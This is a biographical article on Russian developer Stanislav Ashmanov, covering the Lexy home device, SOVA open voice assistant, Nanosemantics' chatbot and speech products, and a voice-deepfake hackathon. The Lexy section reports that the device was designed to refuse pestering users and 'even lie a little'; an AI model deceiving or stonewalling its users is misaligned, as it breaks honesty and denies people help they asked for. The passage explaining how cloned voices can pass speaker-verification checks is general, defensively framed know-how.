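# Stanislav Ashmanov: Career in Russian Conversational AI

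## Education and first work on a talking home assistant

Stanislav Ashmanov is a Russian software developer and entrepreneur who works on chatbots, voice assistants and neural networks. He co-founded the machine-learning company Ashmanov Neural Networks and founded SOVA, a project for an open platform for building voice assistants. He also became chief executive of Nanosemantics, a Moscow firm that makes chatbots and speech technology. According to *Stanislav Ashmanov*, an undated profile on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, his first job in the industry was as a programmer in 2013, working on Lexy, a ball-shaped home device designed to chat, joke and take offence.

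### How a voice assistant works

A voice assistant is a chain of programs. A small program runs all the time and listens for a wake word, such as the assistant's name. When it detects the word, a speech recogniser turns the speech that follows into text. In the classic formulation, the recogniser searches for the word sequence W that maximises P(A|W) × P(W), where A is the recorded audio. P(A|W) measures how well the words account for the audio, and P(W) measures how probable the words are in the language. Including P(W) often lets the recogniser choose correctly between phrases that sound alike. A dialogue engine then works out what the speaker wants and produces a text answer, which a speech synthesiser reads aloud. A chatbot on a website needs only the dialogue engine, because its users type.

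Mass-market assistants such as Siri, Alexa and Yandex's Alice rely on remote servers for this work. Igor Agamirzyan's slides on open-source assistants that run at home, *Решения с открытым кодом для локальных голосовых помощников* (Агамирзян, 2025), list three drawbacks: the assistant stops working without a network, private speech is at risk, and the owner depends on the supplier. Faster single-board computers and leaner recognition models have since made fully local assistants practical. Lexy's makers were already promising an offline mode in 2014.

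The dialogue engine can work from rules written by hand. Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply or an action. For example, a question that contains any form of the word "weather" and the name of a city can trigger a call to a forecast service. Nanosemantics has its own language for such rules, Dialog Language (DL). Writing patterns is harder in Russian than in English because Russian nouns change their endings with their role in the sentence, and a pattern has to match every form. The author knows what the bot will answer and can fix a bad reply by editing a line. But the bot handles only what the author foresaw, so it can't help a user who asks whether to take an umbrella until someone writes a rule for that question.

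A neural network learns from examples instead. Its developers give it many sentences or conversations, and a training program adjusts the network's numerical weights until its outputs are close to the right ones. The network can then handle wordings that were not in the examples, but nobody can trace a wrong answer to a particular line of code. Many products use a network to sort the request and a hand-written rule to supply the reply.

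### Nanosemantics and its neighbours

The company that owns DL was founded before Stanislav Ashmanov began his career. Igor Ashmanov, a Moscow entrepreneur, founded Ashmanov & Partners in 2001 after leaving the web portal Rambler, and built it into a search engine optimisation and online marketing business. In 2005 he and Natalya Kaspersky, also an IT entrepreneur, founded Nanosemantics, which took over the firm's artificial intelligence research. Later offshoots include Wicron, which has built remotely controlled robots since 2012, and the company that developed Lexy. The offshoots share resources with Ashmanov & Partners and with one another, but the companies are not a formal corporate group. Moscow Export's *Nanosemantics Lab LLC* places Nanosemantics in the same building on Vereyskaya Street that Ashmanov & Partners gives as its headquarters.

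Stanislav Ashmanov was not a founder of Nanosemantics. He is easy to confuse with Igor Ashmanov because the Russian press often prints Igor's surname without a first name. The Org mentions no family relation between them.

Nanosemantics had years of practice in writing personalities before anyone needed one for Lexy. In 2009 it opened iii.ru, a website where visitors made and trained their own chatbots, which the company called "infs", and let them talk to other people and to each other. Visitors created more than 2.3 million infs over several years. The company made its money from corporate work. In a description from about 2018, Moscow Export counts over 80 projects for large clients such as Sberbank and Raiffeisen Bank.

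### Moscow State University, Skoltech and Wicron

The Org credits Ashmanov with a magister degree (the Russian equivalent of a master's) in mathematics from Lomonosov Moscow State University, dated 2009 to 2015. Six years is the usual length of a Russian four-year bachelor's and two-year master's combined. If the dates are right, he was about four years into his studies when he started working on Lexy.

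Skoltech's *Smart Home Assistant Robot Takes 1st Place in Microsoft Innovation Competition*, published in 2015 between two rounds of a student contest, describes "Stas Ashmanov" and his colleague Dmitry Suvorov as PhD students at Skoltech. The university is an English-language graduate research institution that opened in 2011 as part of the Skolkovo innovation centre near Moscow. A doctoral student would normally already have a master's degree, but according to The Org's dates, Ashmanov was still working towards his at another university or had only just received it.

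The conflict has several possible explanations. He may have moved from one university to the other during 2015, or held a place at both. Skoltech may also have used "PhD student" loosely; when Skolkovo's chief roboticist, Albert Efimov, spoke about the same team, he said only that it included research students from Skoltech. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct, name his faculty at Moscow State University, or record a completed doctorate. The Org lists the magister as his only degree and omits Skoltech, but this is weak evidence that he never finished a doctorate, because such profiles are often incomplete.

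*Профессор кафедры ИО*, a page from Moscow State University's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics (ВМК МГУ), is about the mathematician Stanislav Aleksandrovich Ashmanov, not the developer. The mathematician was born in Tambov in 1941, taught at the faculty from 1970 and died in 1994. His degrees and posts are unrelated to the developer's.

The Skoltech article also names Ashmanov and Suvorov as co-founders of Wicron. The firm's main product at the time was Webot, a telepresence robot with a camera and microphone on a turret that turned like a head. A person at a computer elsewhere could drive the robot and see, hear and talk through it. It moved at half a metre per second, a slow walking pace. Wicron used Webot to let disabled and housebound children attend school remotely, and a campaign for that purpose on the Russian crowdfunding site Boomstarter drew pledges of 224,000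 rubles, then about 4,200 dollars. Ashmanov's own work on Webot is undocumented.

### Lexy, a device with moods

The Org describes Ashmanov as a developer in C++, Objective-C and DL at a company called LLC Lexy. C++ is a general language for fast programs, common in devices with limited computing power, and Objective-C was then the main language for applications on Apple's phones and computers. DL was used to write what the Lexy device would say, so Ashmanov probably worked on the conversation as well as the software around it.

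Suvorov, the project director, presented Lexy at an artificial intelligence conference in Moscow in September 2014. The device was to be a small black and green sphere with a camera. Skolkovo, whose resident companies included Lexy and Nanosemantics, reported that three companies shared the work. The Lexy company was designing what Skolkovo called the movement system, Nanosemantics was responsible for the "emotions", and Stel Computer Systems was developing the offline mode.

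Lexy's emotions were its selling point. Suvorov said that someone who pestered the device with the same request might get a refusal, "because he's fed up with you", and that it could even lie a little. Skolkovo did not describe the mechanism. In a rule-based system, a mood needs little more than a stored number that goes up or down with events. For example, a third request for e-mail in fifteen minutes lowers it, and a compliment raises it. Each rule carries several replies, including a refusal for when the number is low. A rule writer can produce the effect without any model of feeling, and Nanosemantics had the tools to do this. Skoltech's article instead emphasizes learning algorithms that were meant to make Lexy "increasingly smarter" through contact with its owner. Neither institution published a test of the conversation, and both had an interest in the project's success, so their descriptions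 are best read as statements of what the team intended.

Suvorov also said that a user could interrupt Lexy in mid-sentence and that no competitor allowed this. He said a rival asked to recite poetry would go on for a quarter of an hour. Interruption is hard because the microphone picks up the device's own voice along with the user's. It receives roughly y = h∗x + s, where x is the signal sent to the loudspeaker, h is the way the room and the casing alter the sound, and s is the user's speech. Because x is known, the device can estimate h, subtract the echo and pass what remains to the recogniser. Skolkovo credited a new sound card with making interruption possible and said it also let the device process speech as it arrived, but gave no measurements. The problem was still commercially important when Yandex prepared its first smart speaker, the Yandex.Station. Fraunhofer IIS (2018), a German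 institute, announced that it had supplied Yandex with software for reducing echo and noise so that the speaker could detect commands over its own music.

*Skolkovo Robotics Center to showcase six unique robots at Innorobo in Lyon* (Shustikov, 2015), a press release for a robotics fair, described Lexy as having a personality and being able to start a conversation itself, unlike Siri and Google Now. It could also give forecasts, warn of traffic jams and play voice games. In April 2015 Suvorov was promoting it as company for lonely pensioners. ict.az's *"Skolkovo" creates a robot for lonesome pensioners* (2015) lists chess and battleships among its games and mentions a plan to give Moscow's City Hall ten free devices before 9 May, the seventieth anniversary of the victory in the Second World War. The developers were teaching it poems for the occasion.

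### The Imagine Cup

That same month Lexy won the "innovations" category at the Russian stage of the Imagine Cup, Microsoft's international technology competition for students. According to Skoltech's article, Suvorov and Ashmanov entered the device together, which is the clearest evidence that Ashmanov was on the winning team. Skolkovo's report named only Suvorov, who held up the certificate.

The first place in a Microsoft competition in the headline of Skoltech's article was a national title, though it could be mistaken for a world one. The Moscow final was one of 59 national finals, and its winner earned a place in an online semifinal, along with the Russian winners for games and for social projects. Entrants had to present in English, which worried Suvorov. The world finals followed at the end of July at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, with 50,000 dollars for the winner of each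 category. Suvorov hoped above all to meet investors there and to take Lexy into the American market.

There is no sign that the team reached the finals. Shustikov's release of 29 June 2015, a month before the finals, praises Lexy at length but does not mention the contest. According to Microsoft's *Imagine Cup 2015 Results* (2015), the overall championship went to a Brazilian team, eFitFashion, for a marketplace in made-to-measure clothes.

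Lexy's developers meanwhile built a talking robot with Nanosemantics and the Russian company Neurobotics. It was modelled on the computing pioneer Alan Turing, recognised natural speech and had nine degrees of freedom in its face. Robohub's *Alan Turing robot makes its debut at Startup Village 2015* (2015) says the robot first appeared at a Skolkovo event in June and does not name the people who worked on it.

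### From prototype towards a product

In September 2014, the team planned to finish the design by the end of the year, start making a first batch of 100 devices, revise them based on users' comments, and then put 1,000 on sale for 20,000 to 25,000 rubles each (500 to 635 dollars by Skolkovo's conversion). Lexy spoke only Russian, but the team intended to release versions in English and other languages if it sold.

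*Interactive robot for smart home control. Review electronics* (2017) describes how Lexy's hardware developed. It is a machine-translated repost, published in November 2017, of an article that Lexy's developers wrote for the Russian technology site Habr, and the original may be older. The first prototype was good enough for demonstrations and used ready-made parts, which the team later replaced with its own circuit boards. The computing module plugged into a base board like a cartridge, so the team could upgrade the processor without redesigning the rest. The base board also had a slot for a mobile-network modem, which would let an owner use Lexy without home Wi-Fi. A rounded second board carried coloured lights that showed the device's reactions during a conversation, along with sensors for movement, temperature and pressure. The temperature sensor fits a feature that Skolkovo described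 in 2015, when Lexy was supposed to ask its owner to shut the window if the room grew cold. A five-megapixel camera detected when someone was in front of the device.

The technical director, Roman Zhukov, was responsible for the electronics, industrial design, tooling and arrangements for production in China. The team was preparing for mass production and had gone well beyond a student prototype. But the same article invites readers to apply for a beta test and announces a new Kickstarter campaign, and a company with 1,000 devices in shops is unlikely to have been recruiting its first testers. Neither the Habr article nor the reports from Skolkovo record a finished batch, a delivery to City Hall or a sale, so the evidence supports only working prototypes and a planned beta test.

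Yandex introduced Alice in October 2017 and its Russian-speaking smart speaker in May 2018, more than three and a half years after Suvorov showed Lexy in Moscow. Ashmanov's SOVA project reused Lexy's hardware.

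## Ashmanov Neural Networks and the open voice assistant SOVA

In 2015, while Lexy was still a prototype, Ashmanov co-founded Ashmanov Neural Networks, which built machine-learning systems for other businesses. The Org is the only source for the year, and the names of his co-founders are undocumented. According to his profile on The Org, his role at the company ended in 2018, but the company was still releasing software under its own name in November 2020.

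One of its products found and labelled objects in photos and video. According to ICT.Moscow, a city-supported site about Moscow's technology industry, it processed about 100 frames per second of small (640 by 480 pixel) video. It ran on a gaming graphics card and used a modified ResNet, a type of very deep network in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input and passes on the sum. This lets developers stack many more layers before training breaks down. ICT.Moscow's example of a use was analysing pictures of people to target advertising on social networks.

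Ashmanov Neural Networks and Nanosemantics had separate names but shared projects, software and at least one leader. By 2020 Ashmanov was chief executive of Nanosemantics, and both companies worked on SOVA. It is unclear whether either company held a stake in the other.

### PuzzleLib

The shared software included PuzzleLib, a Python library for building neural networks. In the simplest case, a layer of a network computes y = f(Wx + b), where x is a list of input numbers, W and b are the weights the network learns, and f is a fixed function. To train the network, a program runs an example through all the layers and measures the error L. It then works backwards to find how much each weight w contributed to the error, and updates each one using w ← w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. PuzzleLib supplies ready-made layers and calculates the derivatives, so a developer mainly has to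 choose the layers and connect them.

The library also translates the arithmetic into instructions for a particular chip. The public version of PuzzleLib supports processors from Intel and AMD and graphics chips from NVIDIA and AMD. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch do the same job and have far more users.

It is unclear which company wrote PuzzleLib. Ashmanov Neural Networks built its object detector with it, while a Nanosemantics sales presentation from about 2022 lists it among "our products". One company may have transferred the library to the other, or they may have shared it. In the presentation, Nanosemantics called PuzzleLib faster than PyTorch but gave no measurements. It also advertised support for Elbrus, a Russian processor that the public version does not list as supported, so customers may have received a different version. Nanosemantics had entered the library in the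 state register of Russian software, which matters to public bodies that have to prefer domestic products. Outside developers took little interest in PuzzleLib. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, records 59 stars (users' bookmarks) for the public code, which the developers released in February 2020 and last changed in November 2022.

### The 2018 plan for SOVA

According to The Org, Ashmanov became founding president of the SOVA Foundation in 2018. That September, SOVA (2018) described the project in a promotional press release, *The Relevance of Privacy in the Digital Age*. The release is subtitled as research but reports no study. It presents SOVA as "a prospective competitor to Amazon, Google and Apple", although the speaker and the shop for add-ons were still plans. The name stands for Smart Open Virtual Assistant, and *sova* is also Russian for "owl".

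SOVA was intended to give developers and businesses every part they needed to build their own voice assistant. If someone in a noisy kitchen asks such an assistant whether it will rain in Tula tomorrow, the sound first reaches SOVA Aube, a grid of microphones designed to filter out noise, separate several voices and locate the speaker. SOVA did not publish the method, but microphone arrays usually rely on small differences in arrival time. Two microphones a distance d apart pick up the same voice with a delay of τ = d sin θ / c, where θ is the speaker's angle from straight ahead and c is the speed of sound. If the microphones are five centimetres apart and the voice comes from directly to one side, the delay is about 0.15 milliseconds. The device can estimate θ from the delay, align the recordings and add them together, which strengthens the voice and partly cancels noise from other directions.

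The version of the recogniser that SOVA later published uses Wav2Letter, a design by Facebook's researchers, as Ecosyste.ms' *SOVA ASR* shows. A neural network takes short slices of sound and scores every letter for each slice. A decoder then searches for the sentence W with the highest value of log A(W) + α log P(W) + β|W|. This is the classic formula in logarithms, with the network's score A(W) replacing P(A|W) and an added term for the number of words, |W|. The developer sets α and β to weight the language model, P(W), and the word count against the network's score. SOVA's code can also skip the search and take the most likely letter for each slice, which is simpler but doesn't use the language model.

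The chatbot engine receives the text. ICT.Moscow's *Sova (Smart Open Virtual Assistant)* lists a "dialogue language" among SOVA's components, presumably Nanosemantics' DL. For example, a rule for weather questions would pass the city and day to an add-on that fetches forecasts. The SOVA team called these add-ons "intelligence modules" and expected outside developers to write many of them.

The engine puts the forecast into a sentence, and the synthesiser speaks it. *SOVA TTS*, the synthesiser that the project later released, uses Google's Tacotron 2 design. One network reads the text and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and a second program turns the chart into sound. Russian is harder to synthesise because its spelling does not normally mark stress. For example, *замок* means "castle" when the first syllable is stressed and "lock" when the second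 is. A companion tool, *SOVA Voice Studio*, lets a developer correct the pronunciation dictionary and add words to the recogniser's language model.

Users were to buy modules from an online shop, SOVA Market, with SOVA tokens, a digital currency held in an account on the device. The developer would receive the tokens at once. Google and Amazon already offered developers 70% of the income from purchases inside their assistants' add-ons and kept the other 30%, according to Fomina (2019) in *Battle of the Russian voice assistants*. SOVA did not state its commission, the token price or the total supply, so a developer could not have compared the two offers.

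SOVA also planned its own smart speaker containing the Lexy Board, a small 2015 computer from the Lexy project, and intended to publish the board's specifications. Dmitry Suvorov, by then SOVA's head of embedded software, argued that Amazon had similar microphone technology but kept it from other manufacturers. For businesses, SOVA proposed a virtual call centre in which one program would answer all incoming calls at once.

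According to the release, Ashmanov wanted a system that could go well beyond forecasts and call centres and manage any task, as a human can. He said the ideal general AI would combine "cognitive intelligence" and an understanding of the human environment with much faster data processing than "mere mortals" can manage. The plan offered no way to achieve this, because a shop for modules adds abilities one at a time, and only those that somebody has written. SOVA also said that its users would train the general AI collectively, but did not explain what they would train or how.

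### Privacy and the outside computers

SOVA's main argument against Amazon, Google and Apple was privacy. It said their speakers sat in bedrooms and kitchens, listened constantly and sent what they heard to corporations, which used it to target advertising. This is an overstatement, because such speakers usually send audio only after detecting a wake word, although they sometimes activate by mistake.

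The examples have weak points too. SOVA cited Mark Barnes, a security researcher who turned some Amazon Echo speakers into listening devices in 2017, but left out that he needed physical access to them. It also cited My Friend Cayla, a doll that let a stranger ten metres away listen to a room, but wrongly named Nuance Communications as the manufacturer. Genesis Toys made the doll, and Nuance supplied the speech recognition. A third example, Echo speakers that laughed at night, was a malfunction that could also happen in a device that keeps its data at home. The objection to targeted advertising seems inconsistent with the object detector from Ashmanov Neural Networks, one of the two companies behind SOVA.

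SOVA's answer was to store personal data and recognise speech only on the user's device. But according to the same release, speech recognition, speech synthesis and text analysis would run on a network of computers, some belonging to SOVA and others supplied through SONM and Golem, two services through which people rented out spare computing power for cryptocurrency. The device would pick a computer at random for each request, and nobody would store the audio after processing it.

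These statements conflict, because a device that recognises all speech itself does not need outside computers to do it. SOVA may have meant that a device would handle simple commands and send harder ones to outside computers, or that only contacts and settings would stay on the device, but it did not describe either arrangement.

Deleting a recording after use also protects privacy less than never sending it. An ordinary recogniser needs the sound in readable form, so the owner of the outside computer could copy it first. Choosing computers at random limits how much any one owner hears, but the chance of an owner hearing something grows with the number of requests. If one owner controls a fraction f of the computers, the chance of receiving at least one of k requests is 1 − (1 − f)^k. With 1% of the network and 100 requests, that is about 63%. Fragments scattered across SOVA's network would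 be less useful for building an advertising profile than a complete archive at Amazon, but they could still contain an address or a medical question, and they would go to strangers instead of to a company that customers can identify and sue.

### Funding and releases

In August 2019 SOVA gained a much larger backer, the National Technological Initiative (NTI), a Russian state programme that funds technology projects. The newspaper Kommersant reported the investment on 23 August as 300 million rubles, about 4.6 million dollars, under the headline «К „Алисе“ прилетит SOVA» ("An owl will fly to Alice"). It is unclear how much of this the NTI paid out, or when, so the figure is best treated as a commitment. The software and data that followed are evidence that somebody was paying for the work, but they don't identify the funder. The directory Agent Community, in an entry the company has not claimed,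 calls SOVA a joint project involving LANIT, a large Russian IT group, but this is weak evidence for a second backer.

The project's first dated result was *SOVA Dataset*, a collection of recorded speech for training speech recognisers. The first release, on 24 December 2019, contained 116 hours. By the last listed release, in November 2022, the collection had grown to about 32,328 hours in Russian, English and Chinese. Most of the growth came from automatic labelling, and people transcribed only about 400 hours, all in Russian. A speech recogniser transcribed the largest part, 17,451 hours of Russian speech from YouTube, with a stated quality of 95%. A new recogniser trained on these transcripts can learn the old one's mistakes. The owner, Virtual Assistant, LLC, lets anyone use the collection, including commercially, if they credit the source.

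In November 2020 Ashmanov announced on Facebook that Ashmanov Neural Networks had opened its Russian speech synthesis to the public. He wanted it to be no harder to make "another Alice or Marusya" than a website or a mobile app, according to ICT.Moscow's *Ashmanov Neural Networks opened access to the speech synthesis system* (2020). Businesses could use the synthesiser free of charge under the Apache 2.0 licence, which also lets them change the code and sell the result. He described the accompanying dataset only as free to use, so the Apache licence may not cover it.

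### Alice and the other Russian assistants

Marusya belonged to Mail.ru Group, the owner of Russia's two largest social networks. Like Yandex with Alice, the company could offer its assistant to people who already used its services. When the NTI investment became public, Alice had about 35 million monthly users by Yandex's count, as Fomina reported. The internet bank Tinkoff had launched Oleg in its banking app that June, and Marusya was in beta testing. Sberbank later released its Salut assistants and a speaker with a screen.

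The gap then widened. ICT.Moscow's *Smart assistants in Russia* (2021) cites an estimate that Alice had 45 million users in 2020, out of 52 million people in Russia who used any voice assistant. By March 2021 Yandex had sold over 1.3 million speakers. Well-funded projects could still struggle. The telecoms operator MTS gave testers a speaker in 2020, but the project had reportedly stalled by early 2021.

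SOVA differed from the assistants made by Yandex, Mail.ru and Sberbank in who controlled it. Those companies also let outsiders write add-ons, but a pizza chain that wrote a skill for Alice reached millions of people on Yandex's terms and through Yandex's servers. With SOVA it could own the whole assistant and keep its customers' speech, but it had to find its own audience. Pavel Kaplya, the head of Yandex's platform for skills, advised businesses to work out how to get into existing assistants instead of making their own. He had an obvious interest in that advice, but it was probably right for a company that mainly wanted to reach consumers. SOVA made more sense for a bank or call centre that already had callers and did not want to send their voices to Yandex. Nanosemantics itself worked for one of the rivals, speeding up the speech networks behind Marusya.

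### What remained by 2026

No evidence suggests that the SOVA speaker, module market or token had reached the public by 2026. ICT.Moscow's product page still described the marketplace and blockchain in November 2020, so the project had not formally dropped them by then. The plan for distributed computing led to at least some code, since Agent Community lists a program, SOVA DC, for distributing speech recognition and synthesis over a network. It is unknown whether SOVA DC ever ran on SONM or Golem.

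The recogniser and the synthesiser did come out. A developer can install either on a private server and transcribe recordings or turn text into speech without involving an outside company. This is close to the privacy that SOVA advertised in 2018, but only for people who can run a server, not for someone buying a home speaker.

Development seems to have stopped in 2023. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the synthesiser to 27 April of that year, less than three minutes after the last change to the recogniser, which looks more like project-wide housekeeping than new work on either. The recogniser had not changed again by mid-2025, when Ecosyste.ms' *sovaai / sova-asr* counted 172 stars and 22 copies made by other developers. Those numbers show some interest but don't measure how many products used it. The code relies on Python 3.6, which Python's maintainers stopped supporting in 2021, and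 its trained models are a separate download from SOVA's site, so anyone who wants to modify the recogniser now has to rebuild parts of it first.

Nanosemantics retained the idea of keeping speech on the customer's own machines. CNews' *«Наносемантика» представила корпоративную платформу Quorum* (2026) describes a system for transcribing company meetings that keeps the recordings inside the customer's network. It is unclear whether Quorum uses any of SOVA's code.

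## Running Nanosemantics: products, industry roles and present position

The year Ashmanov took over Nanosemantics is undocumented, but it was no later than September 2018, when a SOVA press release named him as the company's head. ICT.Moscow reported in May 2021 that Arkady Sandler, a specialist in conversational interfaces, had held the post earlier, but gave no dates. Sandler also supervised work on Marvin, the smart speaker and assistant of the telecoms operator MTS. MTS had a speaker with testers by the summer of 2020, which fits with Sandler leaving Nanosemantics in or before 2018.

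The Org lists Ashmanov as chief executive but seems to date the job from 2015 to 2018, alongside his work at Ashmanov Neural Networks. If so, the 2018 end date is wrong, because ICT.Moscow identified him as "CEO of Nanosemantics Lab" on 20 November 2020. The 2015 start date could be right, but that profile is the only source for it.

The November 2020 notice is the latest dated confirmation that Ashmanov was chief executive. It is unclear whether he still ran the company in 2026 or, if not, who succeeded him. Most of the company's documented speech products, prizes and public commitments date from 2021 or later, so it is also unclear how much of its work can be credited to him. Even for the earlier years, his part in designing or selling particular products is undocumented. His clearest personal act as chief executive was announcing the free release of SOVA's speech synthesiser.

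### The chatbot business he took over

By 2018 Nanosemantics had 13 years' experience with chatbots such as the infs of iii.ru, and some of its corporate clients used infs for advertising. Ford's Russian branch used one to promote the Kuga, a sport utility vehicle. In its first two months the bot held 47,774 conversations, the longest lasting three hours and ten minutes. Over a year, 28.6% of the people who pre-ordered the car had talked to the bot. This does not show that the bot sold cars, because people who are close to buying a car are also more likely to ask about it.

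In 2016 the company launched a cloud service that let clients build their own assistants. ICT.Moscow's *Nanosemantics* (2018), a directory entry last updated that December, describes the version on sale when Ashmanov was in charge. The client put a small chat window on its website, and the rest ran on remote servers. The bot could also answer in 11 messaging services and social networks, including Telegram, WeChat and Facebook. It connected to a client's customer records or banking system, so it could look up information about the user as well as give standard replies.

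Moscow Export, which counted over 80 projects in about 2018, also listed six export markets: Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Georgia, Uzbekistan and Belarus. In a sales presentation from about the end of 2022, Nanosemantics claimed more than 115 projects and more than 180 staff. The two project totals differ by about 35 over four years, yet the company also claimed to have completed 40 artificial intelligence projects in 2022 alone, so the counts probably cover different kinds of work, which makes growth hard to judge. Nanosemantics had about 100 people labelling data for neural networks, but it is unclear whether the staff figure includes them.

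### DialogOS

The company's main product in the early 2020s was DialogOS, a platform on which Nanosemantics or its clients build, train and test chatbots. The bot's author lays out the conversation in a visual editor and can use DL rules, a neural network or both. The same bot can work by text or telephone.

The electricity supplier EnergosbyT Plus uses one to take meter readings by phone. Once the bot has the caller's request as text, a classifier decides which of its tasks the caller wants, such as giving a reading or making a complaint. Nanosemantics has not published its formula, but a network of this kind usually gives each task i a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

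pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If the highest probability is above a threshold, the bot goes ahead. Otherwise it can ask again or transfer the call to a person. When it goes ahead, it uses dictionaries or another network to pick out the details, such as the meter the caller means and its reading. A short program in JavaScript or Python can then pass them to the supplier's records.

According to Nanosemantics, customers submitted 30,325 readings without an operator in March 2021 and 223,494 in March 2022. These figures cover all of the supplier's channels, and Nanosemantics did not say how many readings came through the telephone bot or how many attempts failed.

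Its text bot for Belarusbank served 30,000 people a month and recognised 91% of their requests, again by the company's count. However, a bot can correctly identify a question about a blocked card and still give a useless reply. After the bot's launch, 25% fewer customers turned to the bank's online consultant. This figure is more informative, though the drop could include some people who gave up.

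Nanosemantics worked on improving a voice assistant for the Russian bank VTB that was supposed to wake when someone said "Hello, VTB!" Of 115,000 activations, only about 8,000 were real requests, a precision of 7%. The other 107,000 could have included conversations not addressed to the bank, the kind of privacy problem SOVA had criticised in American smart speakers. Nanosemantics recorded 296.5 hours of audio from 330 people, ran several experiments and worked on the component that detects speech. It presented the problem as solved but gave no precision figure for the improved version.

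### Speech recognition

Nanosemantics introduced its own speech recogniser, NLab Speech ASR, in March 2021 and claimed over 82% accuracy on noisy recordings. By about the end of 2022 it was claiming 88% on noisy telephone calls. The company did not define accuracy, but developers usually calculate it as

accuracy = 1 − (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words the person said, S is the number of words the recogniser replaced with others, D is the number it missed and I is the number it added. If Nanosemantics used this measure, the later system made about one error for every eight words. If errors were independent, it would transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰), compared with 14% at the earlier accuracy. In practice errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more sentences would come out clean. A bot that needs only a number or a "yes" can work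 well at this level, but a transcript of a contract negotiation would need checking.

The speed claims are harder to reconcile. Nanosemantics gave the recogniser's cloud version a "real-time factor" of six, apparently meaning that it processes speech six times as fast as people talk. At that rate, 15 seconds of audio would take 2.5 seconds, but the company also said that this much audio took between half a second and one second. The figures may come from different hardware.

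Nanosemantics published a table comparing its speech recogniser with those of its rivals, using test results from September 2021. It had 21 first places, the internet bank Tinkoff had ten, Sber had one and Yandex had none. The company did not say which recordings were used or who ran the tests. The table suggests that its recogniser could compete with those of much larger firms, but the results come from the company selling the product.

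In March 2022 the recogniser and a matching synthesiser entered the state register of Russian software. Nanosemantics trained the synthesiser's networks on 40 hours of Russian speech. One network handles ambiguous spellings such as *замок*, and another determines when a printed *е* stands for *ё*, since Russian texts often leave out the dots.

### Prizes and work beyond chatbots

The National Technological Initiative, the state programme that had backed SOVA, ran a contest called "Prochtenie" for software that checks schoolchildren's essays. In February 2022 the Nanosemantics team won 20 million rubles for overcoming the contest's "technological barrier" in English, and another 12 million for first place in a category for the structure of Russian essays. These prizes are better evidence of the company's skill in analysing text than its own accuracy figures, because the organiser had to compare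 several entries. They are not evidence that schools used the software. The team members' names are undocumented, so the prizes can be credited to the company but not to Ashmanov personally.

Nanosemantics also worked with images. With Remedy Logic, an American start-up, it developed a system that looks for herniated discs, narrowing of the spinal canal and other problems in scans of the back, and suggests treatments. The company said that the system produced a result in one second and removed the doctor's subjective judgement, but it gave no error rate. For the truck maker KamAZ and another client, it built a detector that monitors a driver's face for nodding, yawning or closed eyes and sounds an alarm.

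### Digital Zhirinovsky

The company's best-known link to politics is an avatar of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, the longtime leader of the far-right nationalist Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR), who died in April 2022. On the first anniversary of his death, Roshchina (2023) reported in *Russians plan to create neural network based on dead right-wing politician* that the LDPR planned a "political algorithm" that would use his speeches to answer new questions.

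The party showed the chatbot, with an imitation of his voice, at the St. Petersburg International Economic Forum on 15 June 2023. According to The Moscow Times' *Russian Far-Right Party Unveils AI Chatbot of Deceased Leader* (2023), it answered questions, made predictions and called Russia's victory in Ukraine "inevitable". Such a system needs a language model to write the answers and a synthesiser to imitate the voice, but the developers' exact method is undocumented. Its answers about events after April 2022 are new text that resembles his speeches, so they are not evidence of what he would have thought. The party could also choose which answers to show.

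The evidence for Nanosemantics' involvement in "Digital Zhirinovsky" comes from Startup Village's *Ilya Ivanov*, an undated speaker page for a Skolkovo event. It describes Ivanov, the company's chief business development officer, as one of the project's key developers and a maker of complex 3D avatars. Speakers often supply their own biographies, so the page is moderate evidence for Ivanov's role and weaker evidence that the company had the contract. Ashmanov's involvement is undocumented.

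### Associations and the ethics code

In 2021 Nanosemantics joined the new artificial intelligence committee of «Отечественный софт» ("Domestic Software"), an association of Russian software developers, which had announced the committee in March. That year the company also signed Russia's first code of ethics for AI, a set of guidelines for businesses that use the technology. In August it became a resident of the "technology valley" at Moscow State University, where Ashmanov had studied.

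These memberships and commitments are all the company's. There is no confirmation that Ashmanov himself sat on an expert council, an association's board or a committee. Chief executives often represent their companies in such bodies, but the company could equally have sent another manager, and Ashmanov's post in 2021 is unconfirmed.

In May 2021, Nanosemantics and the Pushkin Institute, a Russian-language institute, made a chatbot called Phil that explains more than 500 recent additions to Russian and suggests synonyms. In December, Nanosemantics and a state rehabilitation centre held a three-day hackathon where participants made training programs for patients with speech disorders.

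### Voice deepfakes and regulation

In April 2022, Nanosemantics and MIREA, a technical university in Moscow, invited students to a hackathon to write algorithms for voice deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings that imitate a particular person. Seventeen teams took part.

One common way to clone a voice starts with a network that turns a sample of someone's speech into a list of numbers describing the voice. A synthesiser then takes this list along with any text and reads the text in a similar voice. Systems that verify callers often use the same kind of list. They compare the caller's list, a, with the stored one, b:

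similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

and accept the caller if the result is above a threshold. A good clone produces numbers close to the real customer's and can pass. Nanosemantics had an interest in both sides of this problem, because its sales presentation also offers voice checks for confirming a person's identity. Making fakes is a reasonable way to test such checks, but it is unclear whether the organisers used the students' work for that.

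Stanislav Ashmanov has no documented statements about deepfakes or AI regulation. His recorded comments as chief executive concern making voice assistants easier to build. Searches can suggest otherwise because of headlines that give only the surname, such as Nakanune.RU's *Ашманов: Мы не догоним США в сфере ИИ, нужны асимметричные действия* ("Ashmanov: We will not catch up with the US in AI, we need asymmetric actions"). That interview discusses deepfakes, but the speaker is Igor Ashmanov.

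In 2021, after leaving Nanosemantics, Sandler told ICT.Moscow that developers abroad do not feel constrained by predictable laws, whereas unclear rules in Russia let the authorities interpret them with bias. He thought that voice checks for sensitive operations needed either regulation or a clear warning that users were acting at their own risk. In the same article, Roman Doronin, chief executive of the AI company EORA, said that attackers did not need deepfakes because they could record a victim's phrases during a call and play them back. A law that covered only synthetic voices would not apply to such recordings.

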